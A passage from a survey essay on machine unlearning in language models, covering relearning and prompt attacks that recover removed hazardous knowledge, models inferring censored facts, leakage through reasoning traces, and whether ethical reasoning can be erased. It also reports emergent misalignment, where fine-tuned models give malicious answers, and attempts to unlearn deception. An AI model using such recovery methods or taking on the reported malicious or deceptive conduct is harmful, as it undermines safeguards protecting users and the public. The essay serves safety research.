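Most people use a model through a website or a programming interface and cannot change its weights. Deeb and Roger concede that safety may only require making information very hard to obtain, not removing it. By that standard, ELM's results are mixed. In Che and colleagues' tests, the best prompt attack still left the score 32 points below the original model's, but the rewordings that Jang and colleagues tried brought back most of what ELM had suppressed in Zephyr.

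Nobody can try every prompt, but Che and colleagues argue that retraining gives a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt could achieve. On 64 of their 65 edited models, the more effective of two kinds of retraining recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. With private prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, this held for 60 of the 65. The estimate can be far too pessimistic, as it was for ELM, but it is the relevant figure for a model whose weights anyone can download or that customers can fine-tune.

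Another objection is that fast relearning may reflect general skill instead of hidden knowledge. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about fictional authors. The model was released before these authors were made up, so it could not have known about them. Its accuracy on other questions from the same collection still improved significantly, presumably because it learned patterns in how the right answers were written. A tester who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model might wrongly conclude that it had remembered something.

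Prompts can mislead testers in a similar way. Feng and colleagues calculate that an optimised prompt of 100 tokens can carry about 1,500 bits, and that about 1,430 bits would be enough for the correct answers behind one reported recovery on WMDP. The prompt could in principle have contained those answers, but this seems unlikely because its creators had optimised it on fewer than ten questions. Feng and colleagues also found a prompt that raised an unedited model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%, so a gain under an optimised prompt is not all recovered knowledge.

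These are good reasons to distrust a relearning result without a comparison model. They count much less against results like Chen and colleagues', where the comparison model could have picked up the same patterns but hardly improved. Feng and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which an RMU model's WMDP biology score rose from 29.9% to 62.4% after training on just five examples from the retain set. That training might have repaired garbled answers, but it could not have taught the model more than a thousand facts about biology.

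### Skills and lists of facts

Most of this evidence concerns knowledge that researchers can list. Deeb and Roger's test requires facts that are independent of one another, and they acknowledge that it does not work for a skill such as coding, because learning half of a skill helps with the other half. Chen and colleagues' main comparison uses facts about invented authors, Mahmood and colleagues study named subjects, and Hong and colleagues chose concepts that have their own vectors. The WMDP results cover a whole field, but they come from a list of questions.

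Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, provide the most direct evidence about more diffuse abilities. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on only the English. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's predictions on both languages until the two models were almost indistinguishable. Judged by its output, the bilingual model had completely lost its Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean, it learned the language much faster than the oracle did. They found the same pattern with multiplication and division in models that were meant to keep only addition and subtraction.

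General skill cannot explain the difference, because the oracle had learned the same English or addition. The outputs cannot explain it either, because they matched. Lee and colleagues also trained a network with random initial weights to imitate the oracle, and it relearned about as slowly as the oracle did, so what remained of the skill was in the old weights.

Xu and colleagues describe similar patterns of reversible and irreversible forgetting when they tried to remove mathematical reasoning from Qwen2.5-7B, but without an oracle it is hard to tell how much of the recovery was new learning. Training an oracle requires deciding which texts teach the skill and leaving them out. That is easy for Korean, which has its own alphabet, but much harder for an ability that a model learns gradually from texts about other subjects.

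## Can a model work out a removed concept from what it keeps?

Choosing which training texts to leave out can be hard even for a single fact if no text states it. Bogen and colleagues call such implicit knowledge "latent information". For example, a model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday if one text says he is going to a party at Susan's house that day and another says Susan lives in Philadelphia. They call what the texts state directly, such as Susan's phone number, "observed information". Complex combinations of latent and observed information are "higher-order concepts", such as gravity, Cubism, mathematical reasoning and moral ideas like justice. They admit that the line between latent information and higher-order concepts is somewhat arbitrary.

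A developer can search the training data for Susan's number and delete every text that contains it. A search can't find the texts that together reveal where Carlos will be, because each is harmless by itself and also supports other inferences. For a higher-order concept, any list of items to delete will remove too little or too much. Deleting all copyrighted pictures of Spiderman leaves photographs of people in Spiderman costumes, while deleting everything about spiders, comic books, the human form and the colours red and blue would remove far more than Spiderman. Bogen and colleagues also give the real example of CommonCanvas, an image generator that can draw Mickey Mouse even though the only pictures of him in its training data came from personal photographs.

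### The tiger and the zebra

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that even the perfect removal of a concept may achieve little. Their example starts with six basic features (ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops) and builds three concepts from them:

- cat = ear + eye + tail
- tiger = cat + big + striped
- zebra = big + striped + gallops

If a developer removes "tiger" perfectly, all six features remain, because "zebra" depends on "big" and "striped", and "cat" depends on the others. A user can then tell the model that a tiger is a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. The developer could prevent this by also removing "striped", but then the model would also lose "zebra".

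In their more serious example, a model that has never seen the word "bomb" might still produce a recipe for one if a user describes a substance with the right properties and the model knows enough chemistry. Retraining from scratch without the word doesn't help, since the model in this example never saw it.

This is an argument rather than an experiment, and it is stronger for some concepts than for others. "Big striped cat" fully defines a tiger, so a user can restore that concept in a few words. But describing phone numbers in general would not restore Susan's number. Hazardous knowledge probably falls in between, because a user can easily describe the goal, but the model may need experimental results it cannot work out by reasoning.

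Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and answers. They don't expect filters to work perfectly either, and they point out that a malicious user can learn from a refusal which recipes are dangerous.

### Facts scattered over many texts

A model can sometimes infer a missing definition from related facts. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements about an unnamed place, "City 50337". Each statement gave the place's distance or direction from a known city, such as 16,900 km to Sydney. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, and the distances were slightly inaccurate. No single statement identified the place, but together they indicated that it was Paris.

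The researchers treated four other cities in the same way. When they asked what the numbered cities were, the model gave the right name 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had inferred. When they asked it to choose a typical food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, it gave the right one a probability of 57%.

The model seems to have made the inference during training, because it wrote out no reasoning before it answered. GPT-3.5 also essentially failed when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements in its prompt. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both.

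City 50337 stands for a dangerous fact that a developer has censored from the training data. The experiment shows that a model can still learn such a fact, but the conditions were favourable. The model had thousands of clean hints about one place, while real hints would be mixed with a great deal of irrelevant text. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge in this way. Models have improved so much since then that this judgment now offers little reassurance.

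Later experiments found that models also infer traits and habits that their training texts never mention. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), some models trained to choose the risky option then described themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites a model that learned to give nineteenth-century names for birds and then acted as if it lived in the nineteenth century. A filter that checks one text at a time would probably not flag a list of those names. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models use facts from earlier training to interpret later examples.

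### How many other facts have to go?

Deep unlearning means removing a fact so thoroughly that nobody can deduce it from the facts that remain. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, define it with a set of facts K and a set of logical rules. A method that removes the facts U deeply unlearns the target k if:

k ∉ Ω(K \ U)

Here K \ U is the set of remaining facts, and Ω is everything the rules can derive from them, including those facts themselves.

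In one example, the target is the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. A model can deduce this from two other facts: Camila's husband is Xavier Ross, and Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. Removing either of these along with the target blocks the deduction. But if the developer removes the fact that Camila's husband is Xavier and the model still knows that Xavier's wife is Camila, it can deduce the removed fact and then the target. There may also be other routes to the target, for instance through Wyatt's siblings. If ten routes have no facts in common, the developer must remove at least ten facts besides the target.

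Wu and colleagues call a set of removals minimal if it blocks every way to deduce the removed fact and no smaller part of the set would. They tested four unlearning methods on data about 100 invented people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. Removing one relationship could require removing more than ten facts, and more than half of the relationships had between 6 and 17 minimal sets.

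The researchers tried to remove 55 relationships, one at a time, from models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. They scored each attempt in two ways. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, measured on whichever minimal set it came closest to removing in full. Accuracy is the share of all facts outside that set that the model still knew.

No method reached 80% on both scores. Among results with a recall of at least 80%, the best was gradient ascent on Llama2-7b, which kept 77% of the other facts the model had learned about these people when one relationship was removed. Removing only the target, without its supporting facts, did little damage. Deep unlearning mostly damaged facts close to the target. Gradient ascent on the two Llama models preserved more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

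A recall of 80% means the method removed only part of a minimal set. By definition, this leaves the target deducible, unless the method also happened to destroy other facts needed for the remaining ways of deducing it.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) applied the same idea to real facts that models already knew, and used other language models to judge whether a fact targeted for removal could still be inferred. It found that the usual tests often greatly overestimate how well current methods work.

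### Cutting the routes at the cheapest point

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, try to limit the damage by choosing which supporting facts to remove. Their method, DUMIC, searches for chains of facts that support the target. For example, a model can work out that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings because Arthur Weasley is the father of both. DUMIC prompts the model with questions about each person. It also decodes names from the model's middle layers that do not appear in its answers, which increased the number of valid chains found by 66% in one model and 18% in another.

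DUMIC then weights each fact by the model's confidence in it and calculates a minimum cut, which is the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every chain it has found. If several chains use the fact that Arthur is Ron's father, removing that one fact breaks them all, and its weight will often be lower than the total weight of a different fact from each chain.

The researchers chose 100 Harry Potter facts with especially many supporting chains. For each model, they compared removing only these targets, removing the targets and every supporting fact they had found, and removing the targets and the minimum cut. The table shows the results for NPO with a retain set, one of five unlearning methods they tried. The forgetting score measures how far the model's confidence in the weakest fact of each chain has fallen, and a score of 1 means every chain is broken.

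| Model and facts removed | Forgetting score | Answers about nearby facts that stayed the same | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, targets only | 0.56 | 95% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, all supporting facts | 0.95 | 61% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% | 81.6% |
| Gemma4-31B, targets only | 0.39 | 93% | 76.2% |
| Gemma4-31B, all supporting facts | 1.00 | 20% | 74.8% |
| Gemma4-31B, minimum cut | 0.58 | 84% | 75.8% |

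On Qwen, the minimum cut broke most of the chains and changed few nearby answers. On Gemma, it avoided most of the damage but left many chains usable. MMLU would not have shown the difference, because Gemma's score barely moved even when four fifths of its answers about nearby facts had changed. The method also became less effective with more targets. On Qwen, the average forgetting score fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200.

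The forgetting score measures the model's confidence in the supporting facts. A model may store two facts without combining them, so the score does not show whether it would make the deduction. The measure of damage, like Wu and colleagues' accuracy score, does not count supporting facts that were removed on purpose, although a developer might well want the model to retain some of them, such as who Ron's father is.

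### What reasoning models reveal on the way to an answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A model can use the trace to combine the facts it still has. Users can also read the trace to find information that the final answer leaves out.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, used RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from two reasoning models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. They then used o3-mini to classify the models' reasoning traces for WMDP questions. A trace counted as leaking if it added relevant knowledge, correctly ruled out a wrong option or pointed to the right answer.

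| Model and method | Leaking traces | Correct final answers | Average on three reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before unlearning | 72.5% | 61.8% | 52.7% |
| 8B, RMU | 19.7% | 30.7% | 49.5% |
| 8B, R²MU | 1.0% | 30.9% | 52.6% |
| 14B, before unlearning | 86.5% | 75.7% | 65.7% |
| 14B, RMU | 31.2% | 30.6% | 48.9% |
| 14B, R²MU | 0.0% | 30.7% | 63.0% |

After RMU, the smaller model's final answers were not much better than guesses, but 19.7% of its reasoning traces still leaked either the answer or relevant facts. That figure includes traces for questions the model answered correctly. A trace that rules out wrong options doesn't prove that the model deduced the answer, because a model that had simply stored the answer could write the same thing.

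Forcing the smaller model to begin with an empty trace hardly helped, and 18.9% of its traces still leaked. Wang, Fan and colleagues therefore developed R²MU, which has the model reason about pieces of the forget texts and also applies RMU to that reasoning. A further term keeps the model's representations of mathematical reasoning from changing. Without that term, the smaller model scored zero on all three reasoning tests.

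R²MU shows almost no leakage in the table, but a reasoning trace also counts as not leaking if it is gibberish. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) applied R²MU to models that had learned facts about invented authors. One model's reasoning collapsed into incoherent text on 95% to 100% of questions about the authors it was meant to forget. This test used different data from WMDP, so the collapse may not explain the low leakage figures in the table, but it makes them much less convincing.

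The paper's own method, REDaCT, leaves the model's weights unchanged. A small classifier checks the reasoning trace sentence by sentence. At the first sentence that reveals forgotten information, REDaCT cuts off the trace and inserts a vector trained to steer the model towards "I don't know", and the model continues from there. In tests on the same model, no final answer revealed forgotten information, and the traces scored at least 0.977 out of 1 for forgetting. A combined score for other knowledge was 0.771 to 0.786, compared with 0.787 before. The model took 5.9% longer to answer questions about the forgotten authors.

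REDaCT suppresses the information without removing it from the model. In the largest test, the classifier found a leak in the model's first attempt at all 400 questions, so the model clearly still had the information. Anyone with access to the weights could run the model without REDaCT. Maccoby and Wang acknowledge that the classifier may struggle with information spread over several sentences. A deduction can be spread out in this way, with each step harmless by itself.

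### Stored, derived and supplied answers

Someone who sees only a model's answer cannot tell whether the model retrieved it from memory, worked it out or took it from the prompt. In the example of Camila and Wyatt, all three processes would produce the same sentence, but erasure would affect each differently.

| Source of the answer | How the model reaches it | Could erasure prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
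| Stored | The weights link Camila directly to Wyatt | Yes, if it removes the link |
| Derived | The model combines Camila's husband with Wyatt's father | Only if it also removes enough supporting facts |
| Supplied | The user states both facts in the prompt | No, unless it damages the ability to reason |

A tester can find out whether an edited model stored an answer, derived it, or relied on information in the prompt by comparing it with a model that lacks only the target knowledge, like the one in a relearning test. If only the edited model can answer, the answer was stored. If both can, the tester removes any helpful information from the prompt and asks again. If the edited model can still answer, it derived the answer. Otherwise, it relied on what the user supplied.

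Although no text gave the real name of City 50337, the model worked it out during training and stored it in its weights before anyone asked about the city. An edit to the weights could in principle remove the name, but deleting every text that gave it would have made no difference, because there were none.

A model can sometimes infer removed information from what it learned from the remaining data. Bogen and colleagues describe a model that a developer has retrained without one person's records. When a user types in the person's address and demographic details, the model infers something sensitive about that person's health from what it learned about similar people. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove a general pattern about health that the model learned from everyone else's records.

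## Can ethical reasoning be erased?

Ethical reasoning is an extreme case of knowledge that a model learns from many texts, and no study published by early December 2026 seems to have tried to erase it as a whole. The closest work has narrower targets. *CounterMoral* (2026) is about editing a model's morals, *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) applies LEACE to the concept of being politically inclined, and *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) tries to remove deception. Any answer is therefore an inference, but the evidence suggests that a small edit can change how a model behaves, while removing its ability to reason about right and wrong would probably also damage its understanding of law, fiction and ordinary human motives.

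### Four things the phrase can mean

A sleeping stranger's diary, left open on a train, can illustrate the difference between moral knowledge, classification, reasoning and conduct. A model has moral knowledge if it contains the information that most people think reading the diary is wrong. It performs moral classification if it rates the act as wrong itself. Moral reasoning means working out a verdict, for example by weighing the stranger's privacy against the chance that the diary names someone to call in an emergency. Moral conduct means leaving the diary alone when the model controls a robot that could pick it up.

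| | What a label would record | How to test an erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Moral knowledge | What a group of people says about an act | Ask the model to predict survey answers |
| Moral classification | How right or wrong people rate an act | Compare the model's ratings of new acts with people's |
| Moral reasoning | Which facts of a case support which verdict | Change one relevant fact and see whether the verdict changes as it should |
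| Moral conduct | What the model does when it has a choice | Set tasks that offer a harmful shortcut and never mention ethics |

A model can have some of these without the others. A swindler usually knows what other people consider wrong, and a model could memorise thousands of moral verdicts without being able to reason about a new case. Removing a model's refusals changes its conduct but doesn't show that its moral knowledge is gone. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), the accuracy of moral judgments after this removal stayed about the same in two model families and fell in a third.

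Verdicts are also easy to sway. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) collected 972,000 responses from nine models that had received hints towards a better or a worse answer. The models followed helpful hints more often than harmful ones on factual questions, but followed both about equally on moral questions, where more capable models did no better. If a verdict changes after an edit, a tester should therefore check whether the question's wording caused the change.

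### Why moral texts are hard to label

Any list of texts to delete in order to erase ethical reasoning would cover too little or too much, as with other higher-order concepts. Specialists can usually agree on whether a text explains how to grow a virus, but moral content has no such clear boundary. A court judgment and a break-up letter can both be full of it without using the word "wrong".

A classifier for ethical reasoning also picks up neighbouring subjects. In *MoVa* (2025), a word-based classifier for the moral theme of authority gives some of its highest weights to "police", "president" and "illegal". Erasing what this classifier detects would damage the language model's knowledge of crime and politics. Better labels would only partly help, because completely erasing a concept also removes part of anything correlated with it.

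People also disagree about the labels, though sometimes less than one might expect. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) had volunteers rate sentences about actions from very wrong to very virtuous. Agreement was 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, compared with 0.66 for ratings of how grammatical the sentences were. But many of the actions were extreme, such as donating a kidney to a stranger or selling fake cancer drugs.

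Everyday cases are less clear. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) uses 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, with an average of 32 verdicts each. Reducing those verdicts to one label per dilemma would hide any disagreement, and knowing that people disagree about a case is part of moral knowledge. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) kept only Reddit posts that had a single, confident moral label. That is sensible for finding a clear signal, but an eraser built on such posts might miss the cases that require reasoning.

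### An "ethical" and an "amoral" prefix

ELM needs only a pair of prefixes, not such labels. For ethics, the prefixes might be "You are a deeply ethical person" and "You are completely amoral".

Suppose a text begins "I found a wallet full of cash and decided to". The probability of "return" might be 0.40 after the ethical prefix and 0.04 after the amoral one. With η = 1, ELM would cut the weight of "return" to a tenth of its original value. If the text instead begins "Most people think that keeping a lost wallet is", the probability of "wrong" might be 0.50 after either prefix, because an amoral person knows what other people think. The ratio is then 1, and ELM would leave the prediction unchanged.

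This pair of prefixes would therefore mostly change the model's conduct and preserve its moral knowledge. "Keep" and "spend" are more probable after the amoral prefix, so training would make the model more inclined to describe or choose wrongdoing, rather than leave it without ethics. An amoral person makes different choices, whereas a novice in virology knows less than an expert. The novice's counterpart would be someone who has never met a moral idea, but hardly anyone like that has written anything, so a model would have little to imitate. These predictions follow from ELM's formula, and no one seems to have tested them.

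Some evidence suggests that moral instructions change a model's internal state. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an immoral instruction shifts that state immediately, even after several rounds of moral ones. But the paper measured the shift with a probe for toxic language, which would classify a politely worded scam as moral.

### What probes find

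Several studies use moral foundations theory, which holds that human moral judgment draws on distinct concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Yu and colleagues looked for these five concerns in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They computed a direction for each concern from about 200 short scenarios, then checked whether the direction also picked out Reddit posts that people had labelled with that concern.

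In all seven models that had not yet had chat training, a direction identified each concern, though sometimes weakly. The lowest AUROC was somewhat above 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Chat training strengthened some of these directions and weakened others but did not create them, so undoing a model's safety training would leave this information in place.

Features matching the moral directions were strongest in different layers in different model families, so a developer could not simply reuse one model's choice of layers for another. These features peaked around layers 15 to 19 in the Llama models that Yu and colleagues examined most closely, in the early and late layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and in the last layers of Qwen3-30B.

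In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six probes on OLMo-2 1B, one for each of these concerns and one for liberty, to tell moral sentences from neutral ones on similar topics. Every probe reached 100% accuracy at some layer, and all scored at least 94% at the first layer. However, each test had only 16 sentences, so a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%.

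The six directions also overlapped, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26 (0 means at right angles and 1 means identical). The average was 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, that Reblitz-Richardson treated in the same way. Moral sentences are often emotional too, and the study did not test whether the shared part is moral or emotional. If it is emotional, erasing it would damage the model's ability to process language about feelings.

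Reblitz-Richardson then trained probes on dilemmas that set two concerns against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. Only about 12% of a typical dilemma direction, measured by squared length, lay in the plane of the two concerns' directions, so erasing those two directions would leave the rest. Some of the remainder probably reflects writing style, since the dilemmas were short stories and the other sentences were plain statements. But erasing the concerns one by one could well miss how the model represents conflicts between them.

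These probes detect that a text involves morality, but that doesn't show they detect moral reasoning. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, comes a little closer. Shi asked models about the same scenarios in two ways, either citing a social rule or mentioning the outcomes for the people involved. One direction tracked the kind of question, and a second, almost independent direction tracked whether the act was permissible. The two were most clearly separated at layer 10 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 11 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 15 of 32 in Mistral-7B.

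The probe for question type was always right on new scenarios that used the original wording. On 32 questions with new wording, it was right 19 times, while a simple search for telltale words was right 24 times. An eraser that relied on this probe might remove little more than the model's response to a few stock phrases. Shi cautions that the results concern sensitivity to framing and do not show that a model has adopted a moral theory.

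Looking for moral neurons has not settled the question either. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) points out that a description linking a neuron to ethics does not show that the neuron is responsible for moral output. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) tested for cause in a two-layer network trained on people's choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. Switching off the neurons that seemed to compute the moral comparison removed only about 8.3% of the network's accuracy above chance. Either most of that accuracy depends on other neurons or the search missed the important ones.

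### What happens when the moral direction is removed

The most informative ablation comes from Cho and colleagues. They subtracted the average representation of 48 very bad actions from that of 48 very good ones, which gave them a moral direction, v, at each layer. They scaled v to length 1 and edited the representations in two ways:

- plain ablation: X′ = X − (v · X)v
- double ablation: X′ = X − 2(v · X)v

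Plain ablation, which removes the moral component much as LEACE would, had no reliable effect even on the model's moral ratings. Cho and colleagues are not sure why, but suggest that models may represent morality strongly or in several copies.

Double ablation of a middle layer in Qwen2.5-7B did lower the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's, from 0.92 to 0.68. But this edit reverses the moral component rather than erasing it. It turns v · X into −(v · X), so a linear probe could still read the component just as well with the sign reversed. Even after the reversal, the model's ratings still tracked people's fairly closely.

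Before the edit, morality skewed Qwen2.5-7B's ratings of grammar and value. The model gave the grammatically correct sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" a grammar score of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10. It also rated objects as less valuable when they appeared next to a wrongful act. Double ablation of the moral direction unexpectedly made the grammar ratings more accurate and raised the correlation between the model's price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, did not change.

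The measured side effects were improvements, but they also show that the moral direction affects judgments unrelated to ethics. A few rating tasks would not reveal wider damage, and Cho and colleagues warn that suppressing morality could have many negative effects.

Other studies add to a model's representations instead of removing something from them. When Yu and colleagues pushed models' representations along moral directions, answers to a moral questionnaire shifted roughly in proportion to the push in 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral concern. Answers about personal values and political ideology shifted too, so an edit aimed at morality would probably also affect politics. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) found that a moral direction changed Gemma 2 9B's choices on 200 short moral stories considerably more than a direction for things that are favourable but morally irrelevant. This is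 good evidence that the moral direction represents more than general pleasantness, although subtracting it from the smaller Gemma 2 2B had no clear effect.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that a narrow change in training can change a model's behavior in general. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code, it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment.

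Follow-up work found that small changes inside a model can control the shift. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found that a "toxic persona" feature influenced it most. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier work in which a LoRA edit of rank 1, the smallest possible, was enough to cause it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reports that strengthening a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Adjusting single features also brought misaligned models almost back to normal.

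Emergent misalignment is better evidence that a model's conduct can change while its moral knowledge stays than that moral knowledge can be removed. A control that changes conduct need not contain the knowledge behind it, so finding one does not show that ethics is compact or easy to erase. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues restored good conduct by fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples, which seems far too few to teach a model from scratch what people consider harmful. A model also has to know what would hurt someone in order to give malicious advice consistently.

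There may not be a single direction that controls misalignment, either. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared models that had become misaligned through different training data. In one model, the misalignment directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned. Answers also tended to be more malicious when the question was closer to the training data (the correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73). *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the misalignment as broad but uneven.

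Cho and colleagues suspect that bad conduct spreads because models represent different kinds of good close together, so reversing one in training also shifts the others. They have not tested this. If they are right, the closeness that makes broad misalignment easy to cause would also make clean removal difficult.

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the origins of the features that caused misalignment and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Removing such features or their sources might therefore damage a model's ability to write a convincing villain. Removing bad conduct also tends not to last. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* reports that ordinary fine-tuning on a few dozen examples can reverse the removal of deception.

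### Traits that leave no visible sign in the data

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from texts that show no sign of it, which makes it hard to know what belongs in a forget set. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which Cloud and colleagues told a model to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on those numbers, sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and researchers also found it in small Qwen and Gemma models.

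A list of numbers has no visible moral content that would lead a classifier to select it. If moral dispositions can be passed on in this way, deleting every text about ethics might not remove them. The evidence that they can is thin. A liking for cats is far simpler than a moral outlook. The paper's title also attributes the effect to LoRA, and if that is right, the effect may have little bearing on how models acquire traits in their original training. Human-written texts, which make up much of that training, may not carry such hidden signals.

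### Keeping one use of a concept and removing another

A developer would still want a model to understand words like "justice" so that it could discuss history or literature. A more realistic aim than erasing moral concepts would be to stop the model from using them to make moral judgments. That would require separating two uses of the same concept.

*ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) tests this kind of separation, although not for ethics. Its benchmark covers 68 concepts, such as encryption and social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information), and pairs 2,583 harmful texts with harmless ones about the same concepts. Kale and Harris trained four models on both halves, then tried to remove the harmful half with four unlearning methods.

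GPT-5.4 scored the edited models' answers from 0 to 1, rating answers to harmful questions for harmfulness and answers to harmless questions for helpfulness. Separation is the helpfulness score minus the harmfulness score. The table shows results for three of the four methods on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
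| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained on both the harmless half and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Trained only on the harmless half | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent made the model safe but removed most of its usefulness. RMU did better, but it reached only 50% of the separation of the model that had never trained on the harmful half of the data. The overlap between the two uses therefore does not by itself explain the poor results. RMU's separation rose with size in the Qwen models, from 0.26 with 3 billion parameters to 0.53 with 32 billion. Which concepts separated well depended more on the model than on the method. Automation was among the best three concepts for most methods in the smallest Qwen model but among the worst three for every method in Llama.

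The test probably makes separation look easier than it would be for ethics. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful texts and GPT-5 wrote the harmless ones, so they might be distinguishable by style alone. The models also learned both sets of texts through fine-tuning, which may store knowledge more superficially than original training does. Kale and Harris did not run relearning tests.

### Skills that contain other skills

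Moral reasoning also depends on general abilities, such as predicting an act's consequences and noticing that two claims conflict. Liu, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) face a related problem in *Disentangling Biased Knowledge from Reasoning in Large Language Models via Machine Unlearning*. They want to remove biased knowledge from a model while keeping its reasoning, which they consider difficult because the two became entangled as the model learned them.

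An experiment with mathematics shows what can happen when one skill contains another. Lizzo and Heck (2024), in *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models*, trained a set of small matrices to perform a task and then subtracted them from the weights of Llama 2 70B. To protect a similar task, they first removed whatever the two tasks had in common. For a direction t in the target task's matrix and the directions u₁, u₂ and so on in the protected task's matrix, the part left to subtract is:

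t′ = t − sum over j of [(t · uⱼ) / (uⱼ · uⱼ)] uⱼ

If the directions uⱼ are at right angles to one another and t is a combination of them, then t′ is zero, so there is nothing to subtract and the model keeps the target skill.

The two tasks were plain arithmetic and GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems in words.

| Skill to remove | Other skill protected? | Word problems | Arithmetic |
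|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.3% | 99.1% |
| Word problems | No | 1.7% | 63.3% |
| Word problems | Yes | 8.7% | 95.6% |
| Arithmetic | No | 8.7% | 2.8% |
| Arithmetic | Yes | 46.1% | 82.5% |

Lizzo and Heck could remove word problems and keep arithmetic, but not the reverse. Their explanation is that the part of the weights used for arithmetic probably lies wholly inside the part used for word problems. That may be slightly too strong, because arithmetic accuracy still fell by almost 17 points in the last row, although they describe this as no degradation.

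If moral reasoning is like the word problems, a developer might be able to remove it and keep the general abilities it uses. But other skills depend on moral reasoning, as word problems depend on arithmetic. A lawyer uses it to argue that a punishment is unfair, and a novelist uses it to write about guilt. Protecting those skills would leave much of the model's moral reasoning in place.

Even after ethical reasoning was successfully removed, a user might restore it during a conversation. A model that could still follow rules and predict consequences would need only a few principles from the user, much as the description "a big striped cat" restores the concept of a tiger. If the user said that it is wrong to read private writing without permission, the model could work out what to do about the diary.

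## Can models or methods be designed so that a concept comes out cleanly?

Most of the methods described so far edit a finished model that wasn't trained with removal in mind. Developers can also act earlier, by keeping texts about the concept out of the training data or by steering what the model learns from them into weights that can be deleted later. Some newer methods for finished models try to preserve knowledge that the concept shares with other topics. All of these methods rely on labels marking what belongs to the concept, but they differ in what the labels have to distinguish and in how much damage a wrong label does.

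### Filtering the training data

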